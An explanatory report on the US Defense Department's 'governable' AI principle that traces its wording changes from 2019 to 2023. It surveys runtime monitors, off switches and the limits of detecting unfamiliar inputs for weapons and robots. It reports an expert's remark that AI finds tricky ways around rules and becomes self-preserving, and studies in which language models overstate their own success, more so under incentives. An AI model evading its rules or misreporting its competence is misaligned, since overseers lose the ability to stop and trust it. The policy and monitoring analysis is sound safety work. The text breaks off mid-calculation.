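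Both the 2012 and 2023 definitions of an "unintended engagement" expressly include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so a strike on the right truck that also destroys a hospital's power supply could qualify under either. If the blast breaks a nearby water pump, and the commander had judged that damage acceptable, the 2012 wording could cover it but the 2023 wording probably does not. If the munition attacks a bus and misses, the 2012 definition arguably does not apply because there is no damage, but the 2023 definition does because the munition has used force against people whom nobody meant to target.

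## What does "governable" demand, and how did its wording change?

The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways. The advisers who proposed it in October 2019 specified "human or automated" disengagement and singled out behaviour that escalates a conflict. The Department dropped both phrases when it adopted the principle in February 2020. The adopted text is shorter and in places broader, but engineers still have to work out what counts as a problem, who should notice it, and how quickly.

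### The Board's off switch

Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for a set of AI principles in 2018. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) traces the request to a revolt at Google, where some 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more such resistance.

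The Defense Innovation Board began with 25 draft principles and cut them to five. It tested these in a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses. It then put its report, *AI Principles*, to a public vote at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019.

The Board's draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems showing unintended escalatory or other behaviour. According to Klare, some members argued that this left too much to chance, and the Board changed it to require a capacity for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". C4ISRNET described the change as a last-minute amendment to emphasise that people must have a way to deactivate the system. GovCIO's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* still printed the draft wording in its account of the vote.

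The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) give little detail about the debate. They record that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", that technical difficulties made them harder, and that the principles then passed with all in favour. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* gives more detail. Danny Hillis, a Board member who had built AI systems, said that these systems find "very tricky ways" around a designer's rules and sometimes develop behaviour that is "kind of self-preserving". He wanted a reliable off switch that either a person or an automatic mechanism could trigger. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, said engineers might build one using separate hardware, such as a dedicated processor, to supervise the software and make sure it never does certain forbidden things.

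The amendment guarantees less human control than C4ISRNET's description suggests. Because of the word "or", a designer could comply with an automatic cut-out that no person can operate. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* explains why the Board chose this wording. The debate seemed to be about whether AI weapons would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which in many cases would defeat the purpose of having them.

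The Defense Innovation Board also did not require that people be able to shut down every AI system completely. It explained in a footnote to the supporting document for its *AI Principles* that the Department already uses some weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". The footnote gives no examples, but an artillery shell would be one. The Board acknowledged in the same footnote that worries about systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

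The Arms Control Association, which published Klare's article, had urged the Board to insist on human control over all weapons and on automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that loses contact with its operators. The Board included no such rule. Its wording would allow a radar-hunting munition to keep operating after jamming cut its link, as long as the munition behaved as intended and had some way to stop if it didn't.

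### What the Department's lawyers changed

Secretary Esper adopted the principles by memorandum four months later. The Department restored the Board's pre-amendment wording on stopping a system.

| Part of the sentence | Draft before the vote | Board's recommendation, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
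| How to stop the system | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "disengage or deactivate" |
| What calls for stopping it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
| Strength of the commitment | "should" | "should" | "will" |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers making the language appropriate for the Department. He told reporters that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations, according to Navy Times. But the newspaper singled out the missing reference to human deactivation as a change that could be contentious.

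Shanahan's account is plausible for that phrase. The Board had never required a human switch for every system, so deleting "human or automated" removed no firm duty. But it did remove the sentence's only mention of a human and its explicit acknowledgement that a machine might have to stop itself. A programme manager who reads only the adopted text could reasonably think only of a button on an operator's console.

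The removal of "escalatory" is harder to dismiss. "Escalatory or other behavior" covers no more than the shorter phrase, but it identified escalation as a concern for engineers. Suppose two opposing air-defence networks each raise their alert level whenever the other does. Both follow their programming at every step, and within a minute both are ready to fire. The Board's wording plainly calls for a way to stop this behaviour, but under the adopted wording a programme office could argue that the behaviour was intended and only its consequence was not.

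The Board had discussed remedies for this problem under its "responsible" principle, but none of them appeared in the adopted text. It pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices hit preset thresholds. As military equivalents, it suggested capping the type or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation.

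Other edits made the principle broader or firmer. The Department replaced "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences", although the Board had already read "harm" to include damage to the Department's own communications and decision-making. The Board had framed its list as a goal, and the Department changed "should" to "will". Shanahan said the Department had gone further than its advisers on the "traceable" principle, because "relevant personnel", not only "technical experts", must now understand the technology.

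Other changes went in the opposite direction from Shanahan's example. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, but the Department dropped "outcomes". The Board had also asked the Department to take steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the Department promised to "minimize" it instead. Lawyers may well have made both changes to avoid promising something nobody could deliver, but both reduce what the Department is accountable for when a system goes wrong.

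### Why "unintended" needs a defined use

People can identify a system's behaviour as unintended only if they know what the system was meant to do. The governable principle mentions "intended functions" but does not require anyone to write them down. The "reliable" principle does, by calling for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life.

For example, a program might predict when army trucks will need repair. If its defined use is to schedule maintenance for one model of truck in peacetime, a mechanic can recognise a sudden run of false alarms as unintended behaviour. But if its only stated purpose is to "improve readiness", almost any output could pass as intended.

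The Board had also asked for a well-defined "domain of use", which the Department changed to "uses". A use can be just a purpose, such as attacking mobile air-defence radars, while a domain also suggests the conditions, including the terrain, the weather and the amount of civilian traffic. A munition searching for radar trucks in heavy snow may be within its use but far outside the domain in which it was tested. The Department also replaced "robustness", which concerns how well a system works when conditions change, with "effectiveness". For weapons, the 2023 directive partly makes up for this by requiring tests of whether AI is robust.

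In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board conceded that defining the domain "can be incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning after deployment. Checking such systems before fielding is not enough, so some verification would have to happen on board while they run. The Board added that testing every interaction among several layered AI systems "may in fact be impossible".

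Even a careful definition does not settle whose intention counts. Suppose a commander forbids attacks near a village, but an operator enters the boundary wrongly and the munition strikes a truck beside the houses. The munition worked as designed and within the operator's settings, but the commander did not intend the strike. The principle has no rule for choosing between these intentions. The directive is clearer because it defines unintended engagements by what commanders or operators meant to target.

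### Noticing, avoiding and stopping

The adopted sentence requires "the ability to detect" unintended consequences. Its grammar suggests that the AI capability itself should have this ability, but an official could also read the requirement as applying to the software, operators and monitoring staff together. Under the first reading, the munition needs a component that detects when the munition's own decisions have become unreliable, while under the second, a trained operator with a clear video feed might be enough.

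The Board leaned towards the first reading for dangerous systems. It wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must detect when they have moved outside their intended domain. In a footnote, it limited this requirement to high-risk purposes in less mature application areas and called it less important where risks are low and the technology is mature. The Department adopted neither the explanation nor the footnote.

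The text sets no time limit for detection either. A mechanic who notices within a week that the truck program has gone wrong has probably lost some time and a few spare parts. A munition diving at 60 metres a second from 300 metres hits the ground in five seconds, and an operator would have to spot the mistake, decide to cancel and get the command through a radio link in that time. "Detect and avoid" implies that detection must come early enough to act on, which may rule out human detection for some weapons, but neither the Board nor the Department specified how early.

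The Board described how a system might avoid harm. Depending on the task, it could halt or contact an operator for guidance. Designers could also isolate a failing component so that its errors don't spread. The Board wanted them to prepare by cataloguing possible failures and the type and scale of harm each might cause. The Board's explanation ends with its strongest demand, that the Department should not use a system whose full use may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. Read literally, that would rule out most weapons, so the Board presumably meant harm that people could neither accept nor control. The adopted principle contains no such instruction and covers only how the Department designs and engineers its AI.

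The last requirement is a means to "disengage" or "deactivate" a system, but the sentence defines neither term. A natural reading is that a munition disengages when it breaks off an attack on a truck and keeps flying, and that deactivation shuts it down. Since the two are alternatives, a system may need only one. The sentence requires the ability to stop a system but creates no duty to use it, so in this respect it is weaker than the directive's stop-or-ask rule.

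"Deployed systems" is also ambiguous. It could mean the individual munition in flight or every munition of that type in service. An army that withdraws a missile from all its units after one bad strike has, in a sense, deactivated a deployed system that showed unintended behaviour. Michael McQuade, who led the Board's work on the principles, described the concern as a system "in the field" that starts behaving in ways nobody intended, which fits the individual munition better. CNAS (2019), commenting on the Board's version, likewise read the principle as a call for fail-safes when a system acts unexpectedly.

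On that reading, the adopted text may be stricter than the Board wanted. A homing missile with an AI seeker and no way to abort after launch would seem to violate it. The Board had included a footnote about weapons that cannot be recalled so that it would not impose such a strict requirement. The Department adopted the sentence without the footnote, so a reviewer who wants to approve such a missile needs another argument.

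The adopted sentence doesn't distinguish between combat and non-combat uses, which leaves unclear whether a logistics tool must meet the same standard as a missile. The Board had expected a distinction. It wrote that the principles would apply differently to different uses and that some might override others. It suggested that "perhaps less or even no assurance is required" if a system puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk. It also recommended that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sort the Department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, with more scrutiny for immature or dangerous applications. Brookings considered this one of the Board's most important recommendations. Without such a scale, an official who applies the governable principle evenly will require too much of the logistics tool or too little of the missile.

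### What paragraph 1.2.f added

Paragraph 1.2.f of the 2023 directive ties AI in weapons to the five principles. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the requirement covers design, development, deployment and use, and extends to the Department's 2022 plan for carrying out the principles.

This mattered most for weapons that don't go through the senior review, such as a semi-autonomous drone with an image recogniser trained using machine learning. Paragraph 1.2.f requires the drone's developers to provide a way to detect unintended consequences and a way to stop the drone.

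The governable principle also applies to some cases that the stop-or-ask rule misses, such as the jammed munition that can still attack within its commander's limits. The principle does not forbid that attack either, because the munition is behaving as intended. But it requires an ability to stop the munition if it starts to misbehave, and with the link down, only something on board can do that. The Board's phrase "or automated" would have made this explicit, but engineers have to infer it from the adopted text.

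The directive adopts the principles without adding detail. It gives no test for what counts as "consistent with" them, does not define "intended function", and does not set a response time. Its paragraph on the principles also applies only to AI, so it would not cover an autonomous weapon that runs on conventional software, even if that weapon had the same fault.

### Are the principles toothless?

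The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), published the day after the announcement, criticized the principles for ambiguous language and for not restricting how the military could use AI in warfare. It described the governable principle as sounding like little more than an off switch. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and noted that the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations, according to PBS.

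The remark about the off switch understates the principle, which also requires detecting trouble. Detection is the more demanding requirement, and a switch is useless until someone knows to press it. The complaint about restrictions is better founded, because the five principles cover how the Department builds, tests and operates AI but don't rule out any target or type of weapon.

Shanahan said the principles were broad on purpose. He argued that specific restrictions could become outdated and hamper soldiers, because "tech adapts" and "tech evolves". He also said the principles were helping to win back support from the technology industry. Critics could take that as evidence for the charge of ethics-washing, although a policy can reassure engineers and still constrain the people who adopt it.

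The principles gave the Department little to enforce at first. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that officials said the Department would not field capabilities that failed to meet the principles, but admitted they had yet to define responsible AI. The Department would use "non-obligatory language" in contracts to ask companies how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," Shanahan said. "Toothless" was a fair description in February 2020, because the Department had promised not to field non-compliant systems before deciding what compliance meant.

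The defence looks better in hindsight, because Shanahan had said that more specific requirements would come later, and some did within three years. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles and set out six priority areas for carrying them out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The implementation plan came in 2022 and the directive in 2023.

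GAO reports that the Department's January 2026 AI strategy redefined "Responsible AI", its programme for carrying out the principles, to include using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The change concerns suppliers' restrictions and doesn't repeal the governable principle, but it shows how much the principle's practical meaning depends on documents the Department can rewrite. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, also writes that officials say AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines.

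For weapons, then, "toothless" is now too strong, because a reviewer could cite paragraph 1.2.f to reject an AI munition that has no means of stopping. If the munition can stop but takes ten seconds, the reviewer would need grounds other than the word "governable" to reject it.

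## Can a system tell that it is behaving in unintended ways?

A system can only partly tell that it is behaving in unintended ways. It can detect that a measurement has crossed a preset limit, but it has no direct access to what its designers, commanders or operators intended. To meet the governable principle's requirement to "detect" unintended consequences, engineers have to turn intentions into limits and add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system while it operates and raises an alarm when its inputs, internal state or outputs leave those limits.

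A monitor on the munition that hunts radar trucks could check whether the camera images resemble those used in training and testing, whether the munition's height, speed and position are within the tested range, and whether its commands break a written rule. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors in a similar way, although its third group looks for signs of error in a neural network's outputs and internal values. The checks use different information and catch partly different problems, so a careful design would combine them.

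### Do the inputs look familiar?

Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on "out-of-distribution" inputs, which differ from their training data. A recogniser trained on photographs of dry, dusty trucks will still classify a picture of a truck under snow, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a separate test of whether an input resembles the training data.

One such test, conformal anomaly detection, comes with a statistical guarantee. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a version for vehicles, with part of their funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On the munition it would work like this:

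1. Engineers divide their images of radar trucks into a training set and a calibration set of, say, 1,000 images.
2. They choose a score for how strange an image is compared with the training set. A simple one is its average distance from the most similar training images.
3. They score all 1,000 calibration images and store the results.
4. In flight, the monitor scores each new image and calculates

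   p = (calibration images with an equal or higher score) ÷ (all calibration images)

5. If p is below a threshold, ε, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and only 12 of the calibration images are as strange as the new one. Then p is 0.012, and the monitor raises an alarm.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance of an alarm is at most ε, or 2% here. Such an image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of strangeness, so it lands among the strangest 2% only about 2% of the time. This limit on false alarms holds even if the score is a poor measure of strangeness, so it does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of unfamiliar images.

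The guarantee also depends on "exchangeability", meaning that shuffling the images would not change how probable the sequence is. Consecutive video frames break this condition because each looks much like the one before.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high for a camera that takes ten pictures a second. The monitor checks 200 images in 20 seconds, and if its errors were independent, it would have a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values into a martingale, a running score that grows only if small p-values keep arriving. In one version, the score starts at 1 and the monitor multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each image. An ordinary p-value of 0.64 shrinks the score by more than a third, while three values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), an alarm threshold of 100 limits the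 chance of ever raising a false alarm on a familiar stream to 1%.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a simulated car that used a neural network to judge the distance to obstacles and brake in time. When they added rain that could mislead the network, the monitor detected the change in less than a second and raised very few false alarms. A munition diving at 60 metres a second could travel up to 60 metres in that time.

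### Is the system inside its tested envelope?

A system can be in an unsafe position even when the image it receives is familiar. An envelope monitor checks for this by comparing measurements of the system's state with ranges that engineers specified.

Dario and colleagues built one for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It checks six quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
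|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

In a real aircraft, satellite navigation would supply the position and motion sensors would supply the angles. If any value falls outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the neural network processes it. The monitor is just a list of comparisons, so it is far easier for engineers to verify than the network.

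The monitor can check only what its sensors measure. The aircraft's declared operating conditions also included clear daylight and no bad weather, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor did not check that requirement. It can also be wrong if navigation signals are spoofed. Because each condition has its own permitted range, the monitor accepts combinations that may never have been tested, such as the greatest permitted roll with the steepest permitted pitch.

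### Do the outputs break a written rule?

The munition's commands can be wrong even if its inputs and state look normal. Engineers can check commands against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that basic temporal logic constrains the order of events, while metric temporal logic adds time limits. A related language, signal temporal logic, handles measured quantities such as distance.

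Suppose the munition may start a dive only if its target has been at least 500 metres from the village for the last three seconds. In symbols:

dive → H[0,3] (d ≥ 500)

Here d is the target's distance from the village in metres, and H[0,3] means "at every moment in the last three seconds". The arrow means that a dive is allowed only if the condition on its right holds.

To check the rule, the monitor subtracts 500 from each distance reading from the last three seconds. The lowest result is the rule's robustness score. A positive score means the system satisfies the rule, a negative score means it violates the rule, and the size shows by how much (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026).

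If the truck is driving towards the village and the last four readings are 550, 535, 520 and 505 metres, the score is 5 and the monitor allows a dive. A second later the distance is 490 metres and the score is −10, so a command to dive would trigger an alarm. The falling score also gives some warning before that point.

This rule refers only to the past. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) recommends such rules for monitoring because a computer can evaluate them from recorded data alone. A rule that the truck must stay 500 metres away until impact would better match what the commander wants, but the monitor could not confirm compliance until the munition hit.

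### How many alarms would be false?

Failures are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the munitions make 10,000 detections in a campaign, and 20 of them occur outside tested conditions. A monitor catches 95% of those 20 and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest:

- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 9,980 × 0.02 = 199.6, or about 200

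Only about one alarm in eleven is correct. If the munition breaks off its attack at every alarm, the brigade stops 19 attacks outside tested conditions but also loses about 200 within them.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the strangeness score needed to trigger one, but the monitor then misses more of the cases it was built to catch. With invented but plausible figures:

| Score needed for an alarm | Share caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | Missed | False alarms |
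|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 10% | 20 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Low | 95% | 2% | 19 | 1 | about 200 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.5% | 16 | 4 | about 50 |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | about 10 |

The right choice depends on the consequences of each mistake. An unnecessary stop may let a radar truck escape, while a missed alarm may kill the passengers of a bus. The directive's phrase "acceptable levels" does not specify how many escaped trucks engineers should accept to prevent one strike on a bus.

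The share of alarms that are true also depends on where the munition operates. If a snowstorm put 2,000 of the 10,000 detections outside tested conditions, the monitor with a 95% catch rate would raise 1,900 true alarms and 160 false ones. Readers therefore learn little about how useful a monitor's alarms will be from a test report that gives its accuracy but not the expected frequency of failures.

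Engineers can use statistics to limit either false alarms or missed faults. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful robot runs to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms on future successful runs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) instead aims for an alarm that triggers with high probability when a fault occurs. That is closer to what a safety reviewer wants, but it requires ground-truth data on when the system's perception was wrong. For weapons, this data would be hardest to get for unexpected conditions.

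### What monitors achieved in 2026

The runway monitors show that catching errors can mean rejecting many correct outputs. Dario and colleagues tested them on 2,212 synthetic images, and the runway detector made an error on about 20%. They combined three monitors: the envelope check, a check on brightness and three other image properties, and a comparison of the network's internal values with those from correct detections. Together the monitors caught just under half of the errors. They also wrongly rejected 31% of all the images, so only about a quarter of their rejections were justified.

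The researchers concluded that availability, the share of the time a system can do its job, was still too low for safety-critical use. They had chosen simple monitors to illustrate the three types, and better ones would probably improve the results. A high catch rate can also be misleading. In a second experiment, the image-property monitor caught every error on extremely bright images, but only by rejecting every image. On images with moderate frosted blur, it caught fewer than one error in six.

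Results for robot arms are more encouraging. The newest robots often run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) monitored four of these models in a simulated kitchen. Their monitor tracks how much of a model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of an image) falls on the objects named in the instruction. It compares this pattern with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ too much for three seconds.

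Across 520 runs with reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 106 of 118 failures and wrongly stopped 16 of 402 successes. Its 5% target for false stops had no formal guarantee, because the researchers used the same successful runs to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold. When they used separate runs for each step so that the guarantee applied, the share of failures caught for one model fell from 87% to 76%.

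The monitor also starts only after the robot has had two seconds to settle, so it cannot stop the robot until five seconds have passed. That delay is reasonable in a kitchen, but a munition in a five-second dive would have hit the ground by then. Engineers could shorten the delay, but that would presumably cause more false stops.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, broke the internal activity of a robot's control network into thousands of features. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", if it reliably matched that event in new runs. Their monitor raises an alarm when the named features stop behaving as they do in successful runs. In simulation, it caught 99% of one model's failures and raised false alarms on 3% of its successful runs.

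The same method did much worse on a physical robot. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random failure higher than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.991 in simulation but between 0.60 and 0.84 on the robot, depending on the task and the version of the monitor, and false alarms reached 13%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the data, because a human operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little failure to detect. That is plausible, but a monitor on a weapon may not have much more time to detect a failure.

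Their monitor can also report which features caused an alarm, and this could help investigators after a bad strike. But for one model, its written explanations identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that tests should cover monitors together with the interventions they trigger, since an alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works.

### Can a model judge its own competence?

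Engineers could also ask the AI system how likely it is to succeed, which is close to what the Defense Innovation Board wanted for high-risk systems. Researchers have mostly tested this on language models, because these can answer in words, and have usually used programming tasks. The results apply more directly to AI assistants and planning tools than to a munition's image recogniser.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short coding tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. In another experiment, models could accept or decline contracts, earning a dollar for success and losing one for failure. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates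 were too high. After failures, some models learned to accept fewer contracts, but all of them remained overconfident.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action during longer tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

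Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a second copy of each model assess the first copy's work on 100 harder programming tasks. The table gives the average estimated chance of success at each stage:

| Model | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After finishing | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
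| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates fell by almost the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the decline does not by itself show growing awareness of trouble. A monitor that stopped work when confidence dropped would have stopped good and bad attempts alike. Instructions to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed tasks that received a confident prediction of success from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instructions lowered all the estimates without separating good work from bad any better.

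Later studies found the same tendency, with large differences between models. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that the gap between confidence and success on one set of computer tasks ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident but only about 82% correct. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy under normal conditions, but the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. Good self-assessment seems possible, at least for answering questions, but greater ability does not guarantee it.

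Incentives can also distort a model's stated confidence. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent answered mathematics questions and reported how sure it was. Its overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, when it reported its confidence within a game about delegation. The gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers also halved, which made its reports much less useful for deciding whether to trust it. A military planning tool that learned from its users' approval might face a similar incentive to report high confidence.

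### Errors on familiar inputs

A network can make confident mistakes on images that look normal. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors and note that engineers can rarely find out why they happen. The conformal test does not catch them reliably because it measures only how unusual an input is. An envelope check does not help either if the munition is flying normally.

Similarly, in the simulated kitchen, most of the failures that Darwish and colleagues' monitor missed were cases where the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. These failures involved no misplaced attention, which is what the monitor was built to detect.

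An enemy has a strong incentive to cause such errors. The more closely an inflatable decoy resembles a radar truck, the less likely the monitor is to flag its image as unfamiliar. Attackers can also make changes to an image that are too small for people to notice but cause a network to misclassify it.

### Why no detector works everywhere

Better algorithms cannot remove the problem completely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that detectors trained only on familiar data cannot, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Every training method fails on some combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, meaning that it does not converge on the best detector available to it as the training set grows.

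*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the conditions under which a system can learn to detect unfamiliar data. If familiar and unfamiliar data can follow any pattern, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting inputs. The main obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of data. If the same blurred image could show either a radar truck or an unfamiliar civilian vehicle, the best decision depends on how often each produces such an image, but the training data contain no information about the civilian vehicles.

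Even without overlap, detection is still not learnable if these conditions all hold:

- for every possible input, the family includes at least one detector that would reject it
- the family has a finite "VC dimension", a standard measure of how complicated its detectors' decisions can be
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept as familiar.

Ordinary neural networks generally fit this description when the number of possible inputs is infinite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, so the result technically doesn't apply to a network that takes its input from one. But the number of images is so large that this exception is of little practical use.

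Fang and colleagues also showed that detection can be learnable in more restricted settings, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the detectors. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also showed that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always stay a fixed distance away from familiar ones, or if the two do not overlap and at least one of them has a smooth enough probability distribution, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

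Snow or a broken lens may well produce images far enough from the training data for a detector to flag them. But an enemy who knows what the munition looks for will try to make a decoy that closely resembles the real target. A reviewer could therefore reasonably ask for evidence that a detector works under a stated list of conditions, but not for proof that it will recognise every new one.

### When the specification is wrong

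A monitor cannot detect a flaw in the specification it was built from, such as the one in the dive rule above. When the truck is 505 metres from the village, the score is positive and the monitor allows the dive. The dive lasts five seconds, and a truck travelling towards the village at 15 metres a second is 430 metres away from it when the munition hits. The munition has attacked inside the area that the commander put off limits, but the monitor detects no error because the munition followed its rule.

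Flaws like this are easy to make because operating conditions are hard to write down. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images from an existing runway dataset against the operating conditions for their landing system. Only 64% met those conditions, and the researchers removed the rest before training. They also point out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify a task, so good limits may be hardest to write for the systems that most need them.

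Ordinary language adds ambiguity. Darwish and colleagues had a language model and, independently, people label 87 robot instructions as feasible, infeasible or hazardous. The labels differed on 13, mostly over whether "put X in Y" could mean placing X on an object that is not a container. A monitor built on either reading would have flagged behaviour that the other allowed.

Errors in data have the same effect. If someone mislabels delivery vans as radar trucks in both the training and calibration sets, the conformal monitor will treat vans as familiar. A second monitor that uses the same labels will repeat the mistake. Finding the error takes a separate source of information, such as a reviewer who rechecks the original photographs or a field trial with a delivery van parked in the target area.

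## When does switching a system off prevent harm, and when does it not?

Switching a system off prevents harm if the stop comes early enough and leaves the system less dangerous than letting it continue would. A loitering munition that breaks off an attack and climbs away meets both conditions. Shutting down an aircraft's flight computers in mid-air does not make it less dangerous, however early the shutdown comes. The governable principle requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system, but engineers have to work out what the system should do once it is stopped.

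### A simple controller behind a complicated one

The usual engineering solution is run-time assurance. A complicated controller that nobody can fully verify operates the system, and a simpler one takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led by Air Force researchers, describe this as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. One widely used form, the Simplex architecture, works like this:

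1. The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe.
2. A monitor measures the system's state and works out where the command would lead.
3. If the system could still recover afterwards, the switching rule lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the switching rule gives control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have already verified.

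The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

With this design, engineers have much less to verify. They verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, and can then retrain the primary controller without repeating that verification. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, because run-time assurance is meant to supplement that confidence, not replace it. A fallback can keep the munition inside its search area, but it cannot prevent an attack on a bus unless the monitor can recognise a bus.

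### The last moment to switch

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no brakes can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate two sets of states. The constraint set, A, contains every state that satisfies the rule now. The safe set, S, is a part of A that the system never has to leave as long as the right controller is in charge:

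if x(now) is in S, then x(t) is in S at every later time t

Here x is the system's state, such as its position and speed. The switch to the fallback has to happen while the system is still in S. The size of S depends on the fallback, so a car with better brakes can safely get closer to the wall.

Suppose the munition is flying at 40 metres a second straight towards the edge of its search area. Its fallback is a hard turn with a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared:

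turning radius = speed² ÷ acceleration = 40² ÷ 8 = 200 metres

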